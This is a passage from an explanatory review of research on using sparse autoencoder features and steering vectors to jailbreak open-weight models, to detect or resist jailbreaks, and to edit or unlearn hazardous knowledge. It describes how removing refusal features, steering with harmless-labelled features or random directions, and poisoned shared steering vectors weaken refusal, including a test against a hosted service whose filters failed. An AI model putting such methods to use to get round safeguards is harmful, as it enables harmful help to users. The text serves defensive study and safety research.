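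Many of the features that the researchers needed to remove to jailbreak the models were inactive at first and became active only after others had been removed. When the researchers left these reserve features alone, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from roughly 600 to 372 on Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 on Gemma. The models evidently have some redundancy in how they refuse, and a feature that looks irrelevant to refusal on a given request may still take part in it. This matters for anyone who hopes to make a suite safe by deleting features from it.

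### Harmless features and random directions

The two studies above looked for features connected to refusal, but in *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested features regardless of what they represented. They took 1,000 features from Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, from which the company had removed those it considered harmful. They steered the model with each feature on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. For comparison, they used 1,000 random directions, which anyone can generate without an SAE.

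In the revised version of the paper, from February 2026, the model refused without steering. The overall harmful compliance rate was 4.6 per cent with both features from Goodfire's dictionary and random directions, so a person willing to keep trying would have done as well with random directions.

Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced a jailbreak on at least one of the 100 harmful requests. The best feature succeeded on 35 requests, and the most effective ones had harmless labels. A feature that worked on one request seldom worked on another, even within the same category of harm.

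The team's only comparison that held everything else equal used a single harmful request. Features produced compliance rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random directions did. With samples of 1,000 and rates of around 5 per cent, chance can easily produce a difference of 1 point, but a difference of 4 points is probably real. Features may do slightly better because they follow patterns the model uses, while a random direction mostly does not. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that an SAE adds something, but the gain is small, comes from one request, and is measured against random directions rather than the much stronger refusal direction.

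The study is also limited to one SAE for one model. In the comparison on all 100 requests, the team applied the features and the random directions at different layers, so one could still work better than the other at the same layer, despite the identical rates. The paper also gives two counts of the features that worked on at least five requests, 353 in the text and 668 in a caption. The higher number already appears in the first version, so the caption is probably out of date. If the lower count is correct, features did slightly worse than random directions, 387 of which worked on at least five requests.

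The rates fell between versions. The first version, from September 2025, reported 11 per cent overall compliance with features, and 2 to 27 per cent with random directions, depending on the model and the request. In the second version, the range for random directions is 1 to 13 per cent. Its more moderate steering probably explains much of the change. The team's claim about SAEs also became weaker. According to the first abstract, features added 2 to 4 per cent to the rates from random steering, while the abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel* listed at the ICLR 2026 conference describes their harmful potential as "comparable".

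A language model judged all the answers and counted incoherent text as safe. When people checked 100 answers that it had marked as harmful, they disagreed with 6, so the judge did not greatly overcount harmful answers. Neither this check nor the classifiers in the other studies established whether the harmful answers were accurate enough to use. Goodfire's own experiments had shown that steering can leave an answer fluent but wrong, so the compliance rates are better evidence of how often models stopped refusing than of how much their answers would help a criminal.

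Korznikov and colleagues built the most effective attack in their paper from random directions, without using an SAE. On requests not used to build it, the attack raised compliance to about four times the rate of ordinary random steering on average. Compliance reached 50.4 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B and 63.4 per cent on Falcon3-7B, but on one Qwen model the attack did worse than ordinary random steering.

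These results seem to conflict with those of Prakash and colleagues, who found that random features had almost no effect, but the two teams intervened differently. Prakash and colleagues removed features that were already active, which changes an activation only slightly unless the features matter. Korznikov and colleagues steered activations strongly in a new direction, which can disrupt a model's refusals whatever the direction represents. The conflict is therefore probably due more to how fragile refusal is under strong steering than to SAEs.

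### The test on Goodfire's hosted service

Korznikov and colleagues also tried one of their most effective features on Goodfire's service, which let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B. The feature had a harmless label, and the team kept the service's default settings. The steered model complied with several harmful requests, though in some cases it opened with a disclaimer or presented the answer as fiction.

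The paper reports these cases as examples and gives no success rate, so they show that the attack was possible but not how often it works. They also show that Goodfire's input and output filters did not stop the answers the team published.

The hosted service is also the only setting in these experiments where features gave users something they might not otherwise have had, since customers did not need the weights. The added risk was still small because anyone could download those weights.

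### Steering vectors made without SAEs

Three studies from 2026 measured how steering a model for ordinary purposes affects refusal. They used steering vectors that were made without SAEs and not designed as attacks, so the vectors are a fair comparison for SAE features with harmless labels.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, made one vector to stop models refusing innocent requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a common data format. They then put 400 harmful requests directly to models steered with each vector. The first vector raised Llama 3 8B's compliance from 2 to 38.5 per cent, and the formatting vector raised Llama 2 7B's from 0 to 11.5 per cent. The formatting result is harder to anticipate because formatting has no obvious link to safety, whereas the first vector contrasts refusals with helpful answers and so has much the same purpose as the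 refusal direction.

The same team considered an attacker who can only type prompts to a model that its developer has already steered. An automated attack that rewrites requests succeeded 77 per cent of the time on the original Llama 2 7B and 95 per cent on the version steered to refuse less. A company can therefore make its model easier to jailbreak by steering it for convenience, even if it keeps the steering vector secret.

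*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and flattering the user. Across six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The changes were usually below 15 points for direct harmful requests, but often exceeded 30 points when the team added a simple jailbreak prompt.

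Li and colleagues traced most of this to the refusal direction. Vectors weakened refusal when they pointed partly against that direction and strengthened refusal when they pointed partly along it. In one of the attack settings, this overlap accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none of it in the smallest.

Korznikov and colleagues found no such link for features. Their 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Both findings may be correct, since a vector for a trait like flattery can easily contain some willingness to comply, while a feature for an unrelated topic may disrupt refusal less directly.

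Later work supports the view that the refusal direction is only part of the explanation. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, averaged results over three traits and seven attack settings, including the plain request. Steering raised the average success rate from 24.5 to 35.0 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B, from 9.0 to 26.8 per cent on Qwen2.5 14B, and from 1.5 to 12.5 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors helped only a little, leaving the rate on Llama at 10.8 per cent. Li and Kasneci then trained a correction for each vector to remove the part that weakens refusal. This lowered the rate to 2.3 per cent on Llama and to below the unsteered rates on both Qwen models, while the vectors mostly kept their intended effects.

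The table sets the main results from the studies of features beside those from ordinary vectors.

| Study | Model | Change | Needs an SAE? | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features removed, chosen for each request | Yes, and the refusal direction | about 0.5% | 33% |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features removed, chosen for each request | Yes, and the refusal direction | about 8% | 70% |
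| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One feature strengthened | Yes | 0% | 4.6% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One random direction added | No | 0% | 4.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Vector against needless refusals | No | 2% | 38.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Vector for JSON answers | No | 0% | 11.5% |
| Li and Kasneci | Llama 3.1 8B | Vectors for three traits | No | 1.5% | 12.5% |

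The teams used different requests and judges, and the averages from Li and Kasneci include jailbreak prompts, so small differences between rows mean little. Li and Kasneci's results are somewhat easier to compare with those of Korznikov and colleagues, because both teams gave the JailbreakBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B. On plain requests, ordinary vectors raised compliance by 8 points on average, against 4.6 points for Goodfire's features. This gives no sign that features are more dangerous than ordinary vectors, though it doesn't prove the reverse, because the steering strengths differed.

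The method with the highest rate in the table uses an SAE, but it also uses the refusal direction and a separate search for each request. Yeo and colleagues regard the refusal direction alone as the upper bound for methods of this kind.

None of these studies compares features with fine-tuning, the other obvious alternative, and none of the feature experiments uses a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Nor do they test the two newest large suites, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs adjusted to chat models, which might represent refusal better. When Yeo and colleagues trained some Gemma Scope SAEs further on chat conversations, the similarity between the refusal direction and the SAEs' reconstruction of it rose from 0.86 to 0.98. But an attacker gains little from a closer reconstruction, because anyone with the weights can already get the exact direction.

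Sharing steering vectors carries a separate danger. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how a malicious contributor can tamper with shared steering data so that a vector offered for a harmless purpose also weakens a model's safeguards.

### What filtering harmful features achieved

Goodfire's filter did not prevent people from using the SAE to weaken refusal, though it may have kept features for graphic crime out of the release. More than four fifths of the features that Korznikov and colleagues sampled from the filtered SAE could be used to get the model to comply with at least one harmful request.

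A stricter filter of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the most effective features had harmless labels and a reviewer who read the labels would have kept them. Removing every feature that resembles the refusal direction would miss the most harmful features, which hardly resembled it. Testing each feature on a few harmful requests would also miss many, because a feature that fails on those may succeed on others. A publisher who deleted every feature that ever produced a jailbreak would discard most of the dictionary, and users with the weights could still use random directions.

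The experiments on Llama Scope suggest that Goodfire's filter also targeted the wrong features for preventing jailbreaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yeo and colleagues found that suppressing the features specific to one kind of harm did little to weaken refusal, and that the refusal features shared across kinds of harm mattered much more. Those shared features relate to things like caution and approval, not violent or explicit content.

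The filter may still have had an effect. The features that Goodfire deleted might have worked more often than the ones it kept, or they might have made the model's harmful answers more detailed once it had stopped refusing. Filtering could also matter more on a hosted service, where customers can steer only with the features provided. None of these studies ran the same requests with the unfiltered SAE, which Goodfire offered to safety researchers on request, so they can't show how much difference the filter made.

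## Experiments on detecting and preventing jailbreaks with the same features

Several teams have also used SAEs, most of them public, to detect jailbreaks or help models resist them, and any assessment of the risk of releasing a suite has to count these benefits too. As with risk, the benefit that counts is marginal: how much better the features work for a defender than alternatives such as a safety instruction in the prompt, a separate filter, an ordinary steering vector or extra training.

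### Detecting jailbreaks with refusal features

The usual tool for detecting something in a model's activations is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Yeo and colleagues compared an ordinary probe, which uses the whole activation, with one that uses only the strengths of the refusal features they had found. They had found seven of these features in Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope and ten in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

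The team trained both probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. They then tested the probes on new plain requests and on harmful requests disguised to look innocent, using only disguises that had jailbroken the model.

| Model | Probe | Accuracy, plain requests | Accuracy, disguised requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
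| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The refusal features score highest on both models, but what counts as a correct answer differs between the columns. Yeo and colleagues expected a good probe to classify the disguised requests as harmless, because the model had not refused them. A random control probe's scores fit this reading. On each model, it was almost always right about one kind of request and almost always wrong about the other, which is what would happen if it gave every request the same label and the two kinds had opposite correct labels.

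The ordinary probe's score of 0.03 on Llama therefore appears to mean that it called about 97 per cent of the disguised requests harmful. That would be useful to a company that wants to block harmful requests, provided the probe did not also flag innocent requests with elaborate wording.

The probe built on refusal features is better understood as detecting whether the model is about to refuse. It could still help detect jailbreaks, because if an ordinary probe classifies a request as harmful while the refusal features stay inactive, a jailbreak is probably under way. Yeo and colleagues did not test this combination.

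In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published tests of whether probes can recognise harmful intent in a user's prompt. Ordinary probes did better than probes built on SAE features on kinds of prompt that were absent from training, which was one reason the team gave SAE research a lower priority. The result is compatible with that of Yeo and colleagues, whose ordinary probe on Llama also seems to have recognised harmful intent even when a jailbreak disguised it.

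### Strengthening a refusal feature

The simplest way to prevent jailbreaks with an SAE is to reverse the attack and strengthen refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The team, from Microsoft and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained its own SAE and held one refusal feature at a high value while the model answered. For comparison, they instructed the unsteered model to consider safety before responding.

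| Measure | Unchanged model | Safety instruction | Feature, milder setting | Feature, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Success of attacks spread over several messages | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

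The stronger setting made the model refuse nearly all harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless ones and cut its mathematics score by more than half. The model never refused a test question, so excessive refusal does not explain the lower test scores, and the feature evidently affected much more than refusal.

The safety instruction worked better than either feature setting against the attacks spread over several messages, and it barely reduced the model's performance in knowledge or mathematics. But on a second set of harmless requests, chosen because they sound dangerous, the model refused 55.2 per cent with the instruction and 45.6 per cent with the stronger feature setting.

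### Restoring the features that a jailbreak weakens

Later work by a team at Apple suggests that part of the problem was relying on a single feature. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, built their defence from pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. They compared the features active on the words that both prompts share, and used a statistical test to keep only the features that the jailbreak shifted consistently. While the model runs, the defence adds the average shift back:

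x′ = x + α Σ Δ_i d_i

This applies the earlier steering formula to many features at once. The sum runs over the chosen features, and Δ_i is the average amount by which the jailbreaks weakened feature i. Effective protection often required tens or hundreds of features.

The correction is a single fixed vector, so a company needs the SAE only to calculate the vector. Running the SAE on every token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

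The team used Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and an SAE that independent researchers had published for Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives safety scores out of 100, where a higher score means less harmful answers to twelve kinds of jailbreak. For each kind of steering, it shows the safest setting that lowered the model's score by no more than about 10 points on any of three tests: general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. The filter is OpenAI's moderation service, which screens prompts before they reach the model.

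| Model | No defence | Reminder in the prompt | Filter on prompts | Ordinary steering vector | SAE features | Instruction-following lost with SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 82.2 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 9.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 84.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 9.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 82.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 7.4 points |

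SAE features did better than an ordinary steering vector on every model, though only barely on Gemma 2 9B. The advantage was larger against kinds of jailbreak that the team had not used to build the defence. Choosing the features carefully was essential, and applying the same comparison of shared words to ordinary activations did not improve safety. This is better evidence that an SAE contributes something of its own than any of the jailbreaking experiments provide.

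The SAE features compare less favourably with defences that do not change activations. On Llama, a reminder to behave responsibly worked better than the SAE features and had no measurable downside. The external filter scored highest on all four models, although the comparison does not count harmless requests that it would block by mistake.

Extra training also sometimes outperformed the SAE features. On Qwen, a form of adversarial training reached a safety score of 79.5 and reduced instruction-following by only 3.7 points, half the reduction caused by the SAE features. On Llama and Gemma 2 9B, the same training raised safety above 99 but reduced instruction-following by more than 50 points.

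Assogba and colleagues emphasise that the strength of their defence is adjustable, so a company can accept more damage in return for more safety. The adjustment matters against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. PAIR reduced the undefended models' safety scores to 17 to 22. With damage limited to 10 points, SAE features raised the scores to 25 to 36, and the filter did slightly better. With a limit of 25 points, the features raised scores to 63 to 68 on three of the models, well above the filter's, but only to 34 on Gemma 2 9B.

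At its most extreme, the defence raised safety scores above 98 on every model, but the answers became mostly or completely unreadable. A model that writes nonsense gives no harmful help, so a safety score means little without measures of the damage to the model's answers.

### Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the model's activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, without choosing any features. The later layers therefore received only information that had passed through a small number of active features. They tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and from public releases for the other two families.

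The main attacks add a string of text to a harmful request and refine the string using access to the model's internals, including the SAE. The median success rate of one such attack, GCG, fell from 55.0 per cent on the undefended models to 19.1 per cent on the defended ones, and that of another, BEAST, fell from 19.4 to 9.7 per cent.

The benefit was less certain for ready-made jailbreak prompts. Their average success rate fell from 23.2 to 16.0 per cent when scored by one automatic judge, and from 44.8 to 41.4 per cent when scored by another. The second drop could be due to chance.

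The authors attribute the protection to compression, because few features can pass through the SAE and an attacker therefore has less room to manipulate the model. In line with this, SAEs with fewer active features gave more protection against attack strings made on undefended models. But the reconstruction also loses information that the model needs, and the damage depends on where in the model the replacement happens. At badly chosen points, the defended model answered more harmful requests that had no attack string, with success rates as high as 23.9 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B.

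Saiyed and colleagues also ran GCG for three times as many steps on two of the models. Strings made on the undefended models became no more effective against the defended ones. Strings made with the SAE in place improved substantially, most clearly against the undefended models. An attacker who knows about the SAE and runs GCG for longer may therefore regain some of the success lost to the defense.

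### Explaining individual jailbreaks

SAEs can also help defenders diagnose a jailbreak after it has succeeded. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest set of feature changes that would make a model refuse again. Their method compares the jailbreak with the plain request the model refused, and changes one feature on one token at a time.

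On Llama 3.1 8B, the method needed about six changes on average, while earlier methods, including an adapted version of Yeo and colleagues' method, usually failed even after 20. On Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, it needed about nine changes in the parts of the model where it worked reliably. The pair also tested Qwen3 8B with Qwen-Scope, so the two newest large suites, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, have been tested for defense, although the jailbreaking experiments did not use them.

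In one example, a prompt told Llama that it was in a special developer mode. Strengthening a feature for harmful requests and weakening one for harmless questions about code restored refusal. The prompt seems to have worked partly by making a dangerous request resemble an ordinary request for programming help. An ordinary steering vector can also restore refusal, but it doesn't provide this kind of explanation.

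The method needs the plain version of a disguised request, which a company does not have when the request arrives, so it is useful for investigation but not as a live defence. Kumar and Ahuja mostly judged refusal by the first token of the answer, and they report that interpreting the features was slow and error-prone in some parts of the model. Assogba and colleagues also had trouble with interpretation. Some of the features most useful to their defence on Llama were labelled as relating to musicians, health drinks or computer code, so a defender who searched the labels for words like "danger" would have missed many of them.

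Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, used Gemma Scope to find groups of features that make Gemma 2 2B's answers more harmful when strengthened. They wanted to help defenders target these features, but they did not test a defence.

### Why defenders and attackers gain unequally

All the preventive methods above change activations while a model runs, so they protect the model only when the defender runs it. A company that offers Llama or Qwen through a website can apply a correction to every answer, and customers cannot switch it off, but someone who downloads the same model can run it without the correction. Even if the developer had built the fixed vector of Assogba and colleagues into the published weights, that person could subtract it.

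Prompt reminders and external filters have the same weakness, and fine-tuning can often undo even safety training.

The defender of a hosted model has the advantage, because customers normally cannot reach the activations. An attacker who downloads a model can use features freely and ignore every defence that depends on them, but gains little from a suite, since the refusal direction works at least as well. Companies that host open-weight models therefore stand to gain most from published features, though the experiments suggest that many of them should try a reminder or a filter first.

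Publishing a suite can also make these companies' defences easier to get around. If a company builds its defence from public SAEs, an attacker can approximate that defence on a private copy of the model, refine prompts against it, and then use those prompts on the company's service. A company could make this harder by training its own SAE and keeping it secret, but that would take time and computing power that a public suite would have saved.

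## Experiments on editing models with published features

Besides refusal, people may want to change the subjects a model brings up, the language it answers in, or what it knows. Researchers have used published features to change all three, nearly always with harmless or protective aims, so their results are only indirect evidence about misuse. The results do show how well such edits work and what rival methods achieve.

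### Steering, guided fine-tuning and unlearning

| Edit | What it changes | Permanent? | Is the suite still necessary afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | No, unless someone builds a fixed vector into the weights | Only the chosen direction, or one SAE if the method resets a feature's strength |
| Fine-tuning guided by features | Weights | Yes | No |
| Unlearning while the model runs | Activations | No | Yes, to detect when the unwanted features are active |
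| Unlearning by fine-tuning | Weights | Yes | No |

Guided fine-tuning uses an SAE to measure chosen features during training and penalises the model when those features are too strong. The resulting change is in the weights, so the developer can delete the SAE once training ends. Unlearning can change either the activations or the weights.

Whether an edit is permanent matters for misuse because someone who wants to distribute an altered model would rather share changed weights, which others can run like any other model.

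### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

The best-known comparison of steering with other ways to control a model comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took concepts from the feature labels for Gemma Scope and tried to make the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

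score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any scale makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by producing nonsensical text that mentions the concept.

| Method | What it requires | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description of the concept | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Example answers; trains all the weights | 0.676 |
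| LoRA | Example answers; trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| Ordinary steering vector | Example answers with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | The published SAE and a feature label | 0.165 |

The SAE features ranked last among these five methods. Their main convenience is that they need no example answers, but Wu and colleagues had a language model write such examples for less than one US cent per concept.

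Prompting ranked first on harmless concepts, but safety training teaches models to resist harmful prompts. Fine-tuning is therefore the more relevant comparison for misuse, and LoRA, a fine-tuning method, scored nearly four times as high as the SAE features.

Wu and colleagues blame part of the poor result on the automatically generated labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas. But choosing features using labelled examples did not solve the problem, and scored 0.157.

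### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that most of the gap came from choosing the wrong features. A feature that responds to a concept in the text often does little to make the model write about that concept. In one example, a feature active on the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. They therefore strengthened each feature briefly on a neutral prompt and kept only those that made the expected words more likely.

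With the strictest filter, SAE features scored 0.546 and 0.470 at the two points tested in Gemma 2 9B. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the same points, and prompts had scored more than 1.07.

The filter explains only part of this improvement. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without it, the features scored 0.293 and 0.387, against 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference. The filter raised the scores from this rerun by 86 and 21 per cent.

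The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. In a separate test, a much more lenient filter still discarded about 60 per cent of randomly chosen features. Someone who wants to steer a model toward a particular concept may therefore find no feature that does it well, whereas LoRA needs only examples of the concept.

Later work supports the view that how features are selected matters. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the second reply to *AxBench*, matched Gemma Scope features to the tags users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On several of the site's forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for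 producing it.

In one experiment, SAE steering worked better than prompting. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to make a model ask a certain kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, vectors that each combined 100 Gemma Scope features outperformed a prompt instruction for five of the seven kinds. The comparison somewhat favours steering, since Morise reports the best result from a range of steering strengths. The method also used at least 10,000 example texts for each kind of question, over a hundred times as many as Wu and colleagues used to train LoRA on a concept, so using the suite this way does not save the work of collecting examples.

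### How reliable steering is

Average scores don't show how much steering results depend on the settings. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B to try to repeat well-known steering results from Anthropic. They reproduced the basic effects, but found that steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. They urge "major caution" about generalising from successful demonstrations.

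They are concerned that steering is too unreliable for safety-critical uses. Unreliability is less of a problem for an attacker, who can try many settings and keep the one that works, than for a defender, who needs a setting that works on unseen requests.

Larger models may also resist steering to some extent. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday and technical tasks while strengthening an unrelated feature. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

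Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8 per cent of trials. The four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, the models never restarted in nearly 7,900 trials. An added instruction to get back on track after any digression raised the 70B model's rate to 14.8 per cent.

The experiments used Goodfire's SAEs and Gemma Scope, but the effect is not specific to SAEs, because vectors made from Wikipedia text without an SAE gave a similar rate of 3.6 per cent. The study also does not establish that size is the cause, since the 70B model differs from the others in its training too. The measure counts only recoveries that the model announces, so models may recover more often than it shows.

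This resistance is weak protection for now, because the 70B model made no announced recovery in more than nine out of ten trials. McKenzie and colleagues did not use harmful requests, so it is unknown whether a model steered away from refusing would start refusing again halfway through an answer. They point out that resistance would also interfere with steering meant to make a model safer.

### Fine-tuning guided by Qwen-Scope

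The Qwen team went beyond steering and made a lasting repair to the language-switching fault described earlier. They first found that the Chinese feature's score rises over several tokens before the model switches to Chinese. Removing that feature just before the switch made switching less common, while removing a feature for another language had almost no effect.

They then added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. In simplified form, training minimises

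L = L_text + λ Σ_s max(0, a_s(x) − m_s)

L_text is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts the example answers. The sum runs over the features for the unwanted language, where a_s(x) is a feature's score before the sparsity rule is applied and m_s is that feature's average score in the language of the text. The penalty, weighted by λ, is zero when the score is at or below this average and grows as the score rises above it.

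The team compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from scores given to its own answers), and fine-tuning with a different penalty. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language after training on the larger of the team's two training sets.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better of the two rivals | Guided by features |
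|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The features helped in every case, but on the larger model they barely beat the better competing method at preventing output in Chinese. Side effects were modest in the runs aimed at Chinese, where the two models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and translation differed by less than 3 points from their scores after ordinary fine-tuning.

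The team chose not to use the same penalty on endless repetition. The features that are active when a model gets stuck are also active when repetition is appropriate, such as when it copies out the options of a multiple-choice question, so suppressing them in training might have damaged this normal behaviour. Instead, during reinforcement learning, the team added one of the steered bad answers mentioned earlier to each group of the model's normal answers as a negative example. Repetition fell faster and further than under ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested, the largest of which has 30 billion parameters.

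Both repairs are permanent, and both show that a published suite can improve on standard training when the target is narrow. In principle, the penalty could act on a feature for caution as well as on one for Chinese. But guided fine-tuning needs an SAE in addition to the training set, computing power and ability to train a model that ordinary fine-tuning needs, so it is unlikely to be the easier way to remove a safeguard. Its advantage might be precision, but the Qwen team tested that only on faults that developers want to fix.

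### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Most work on unlearning with SAEs uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 per cent of them right.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, made an early attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B using Gemma Scope. They forced chosen biology features to a negative value whenever those features became active. Setting a feature to zero did not work. They compared this method with RMU, an established method that fine-tunes a few layers to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text. Editing the features could lower the score on hazardous questions as much as RMU did, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects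 such as history and geography more. It did less damage than RMU to the model's predictions of ordinary text.

Farrell and colleagues changed only activations, so the knowledge stayed in the weights. They suggested the method might still be useful for models available only through a hosted service.

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) made the change permanent. Their method finds features that are much more active on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field, then fine-tunes the model with LoRA to keep those features inactive. The training also keeps the model's activations on harmless texts close to their original values. The team used Llama Scope and Gemma Scope and compared CRISP with two other fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM. The table gives the biology results for CRISP and RMU, which did better than ELM in that field. The first three columns of results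 are percentages of correct answers. Fluency is scored from 0 to 2 on text about biological topics.

| Model | Version | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
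| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP reduced both models' accuracy on the hazardous questions to near chance, and it reduced their knowledge of ordinary biology much less than RMU did. The main side effect was on writing, with Llama's fluency on biological topics falling by more than a third, compared with more than half under RMU.

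The results for computer security were weaker, partly because the models had less knowledge to remove. CRISP reduced Gemma's score from 33.9 to 27.3 per cent. On the team's combined measure of forgetting, retained knowledge and writing quality, the edited Gemma did slightly worse than the original.

An edit can also lower a model's score on hazardous questions simply by breaking the model. Seo and Kim (2026) examined this in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEs they had trained for the study on LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked text over many rounds. They fine-tuned the model to suppress either features linked to computer security or random directions. With strong suppression, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 43.0 to 26.8 per cent for the features and to 32.4 per cent for random directions. Suppressing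 the features also reduced general knowledge more. But when asked to write out answers to 100 of the questions, the two edited models returned nothing for 91 and 90 of them, respectively. With weak suppression, random directions lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions as much as the features did, averaged over three training runs.

Ashuach and colleagues guard against this problem by measuring fluency. CRISP's good scores on ordinary biology are also hard to explain by general damage. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may remain in the model and leave open whether an attacker could extract it.

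### Whether features can restore what unlearning removed

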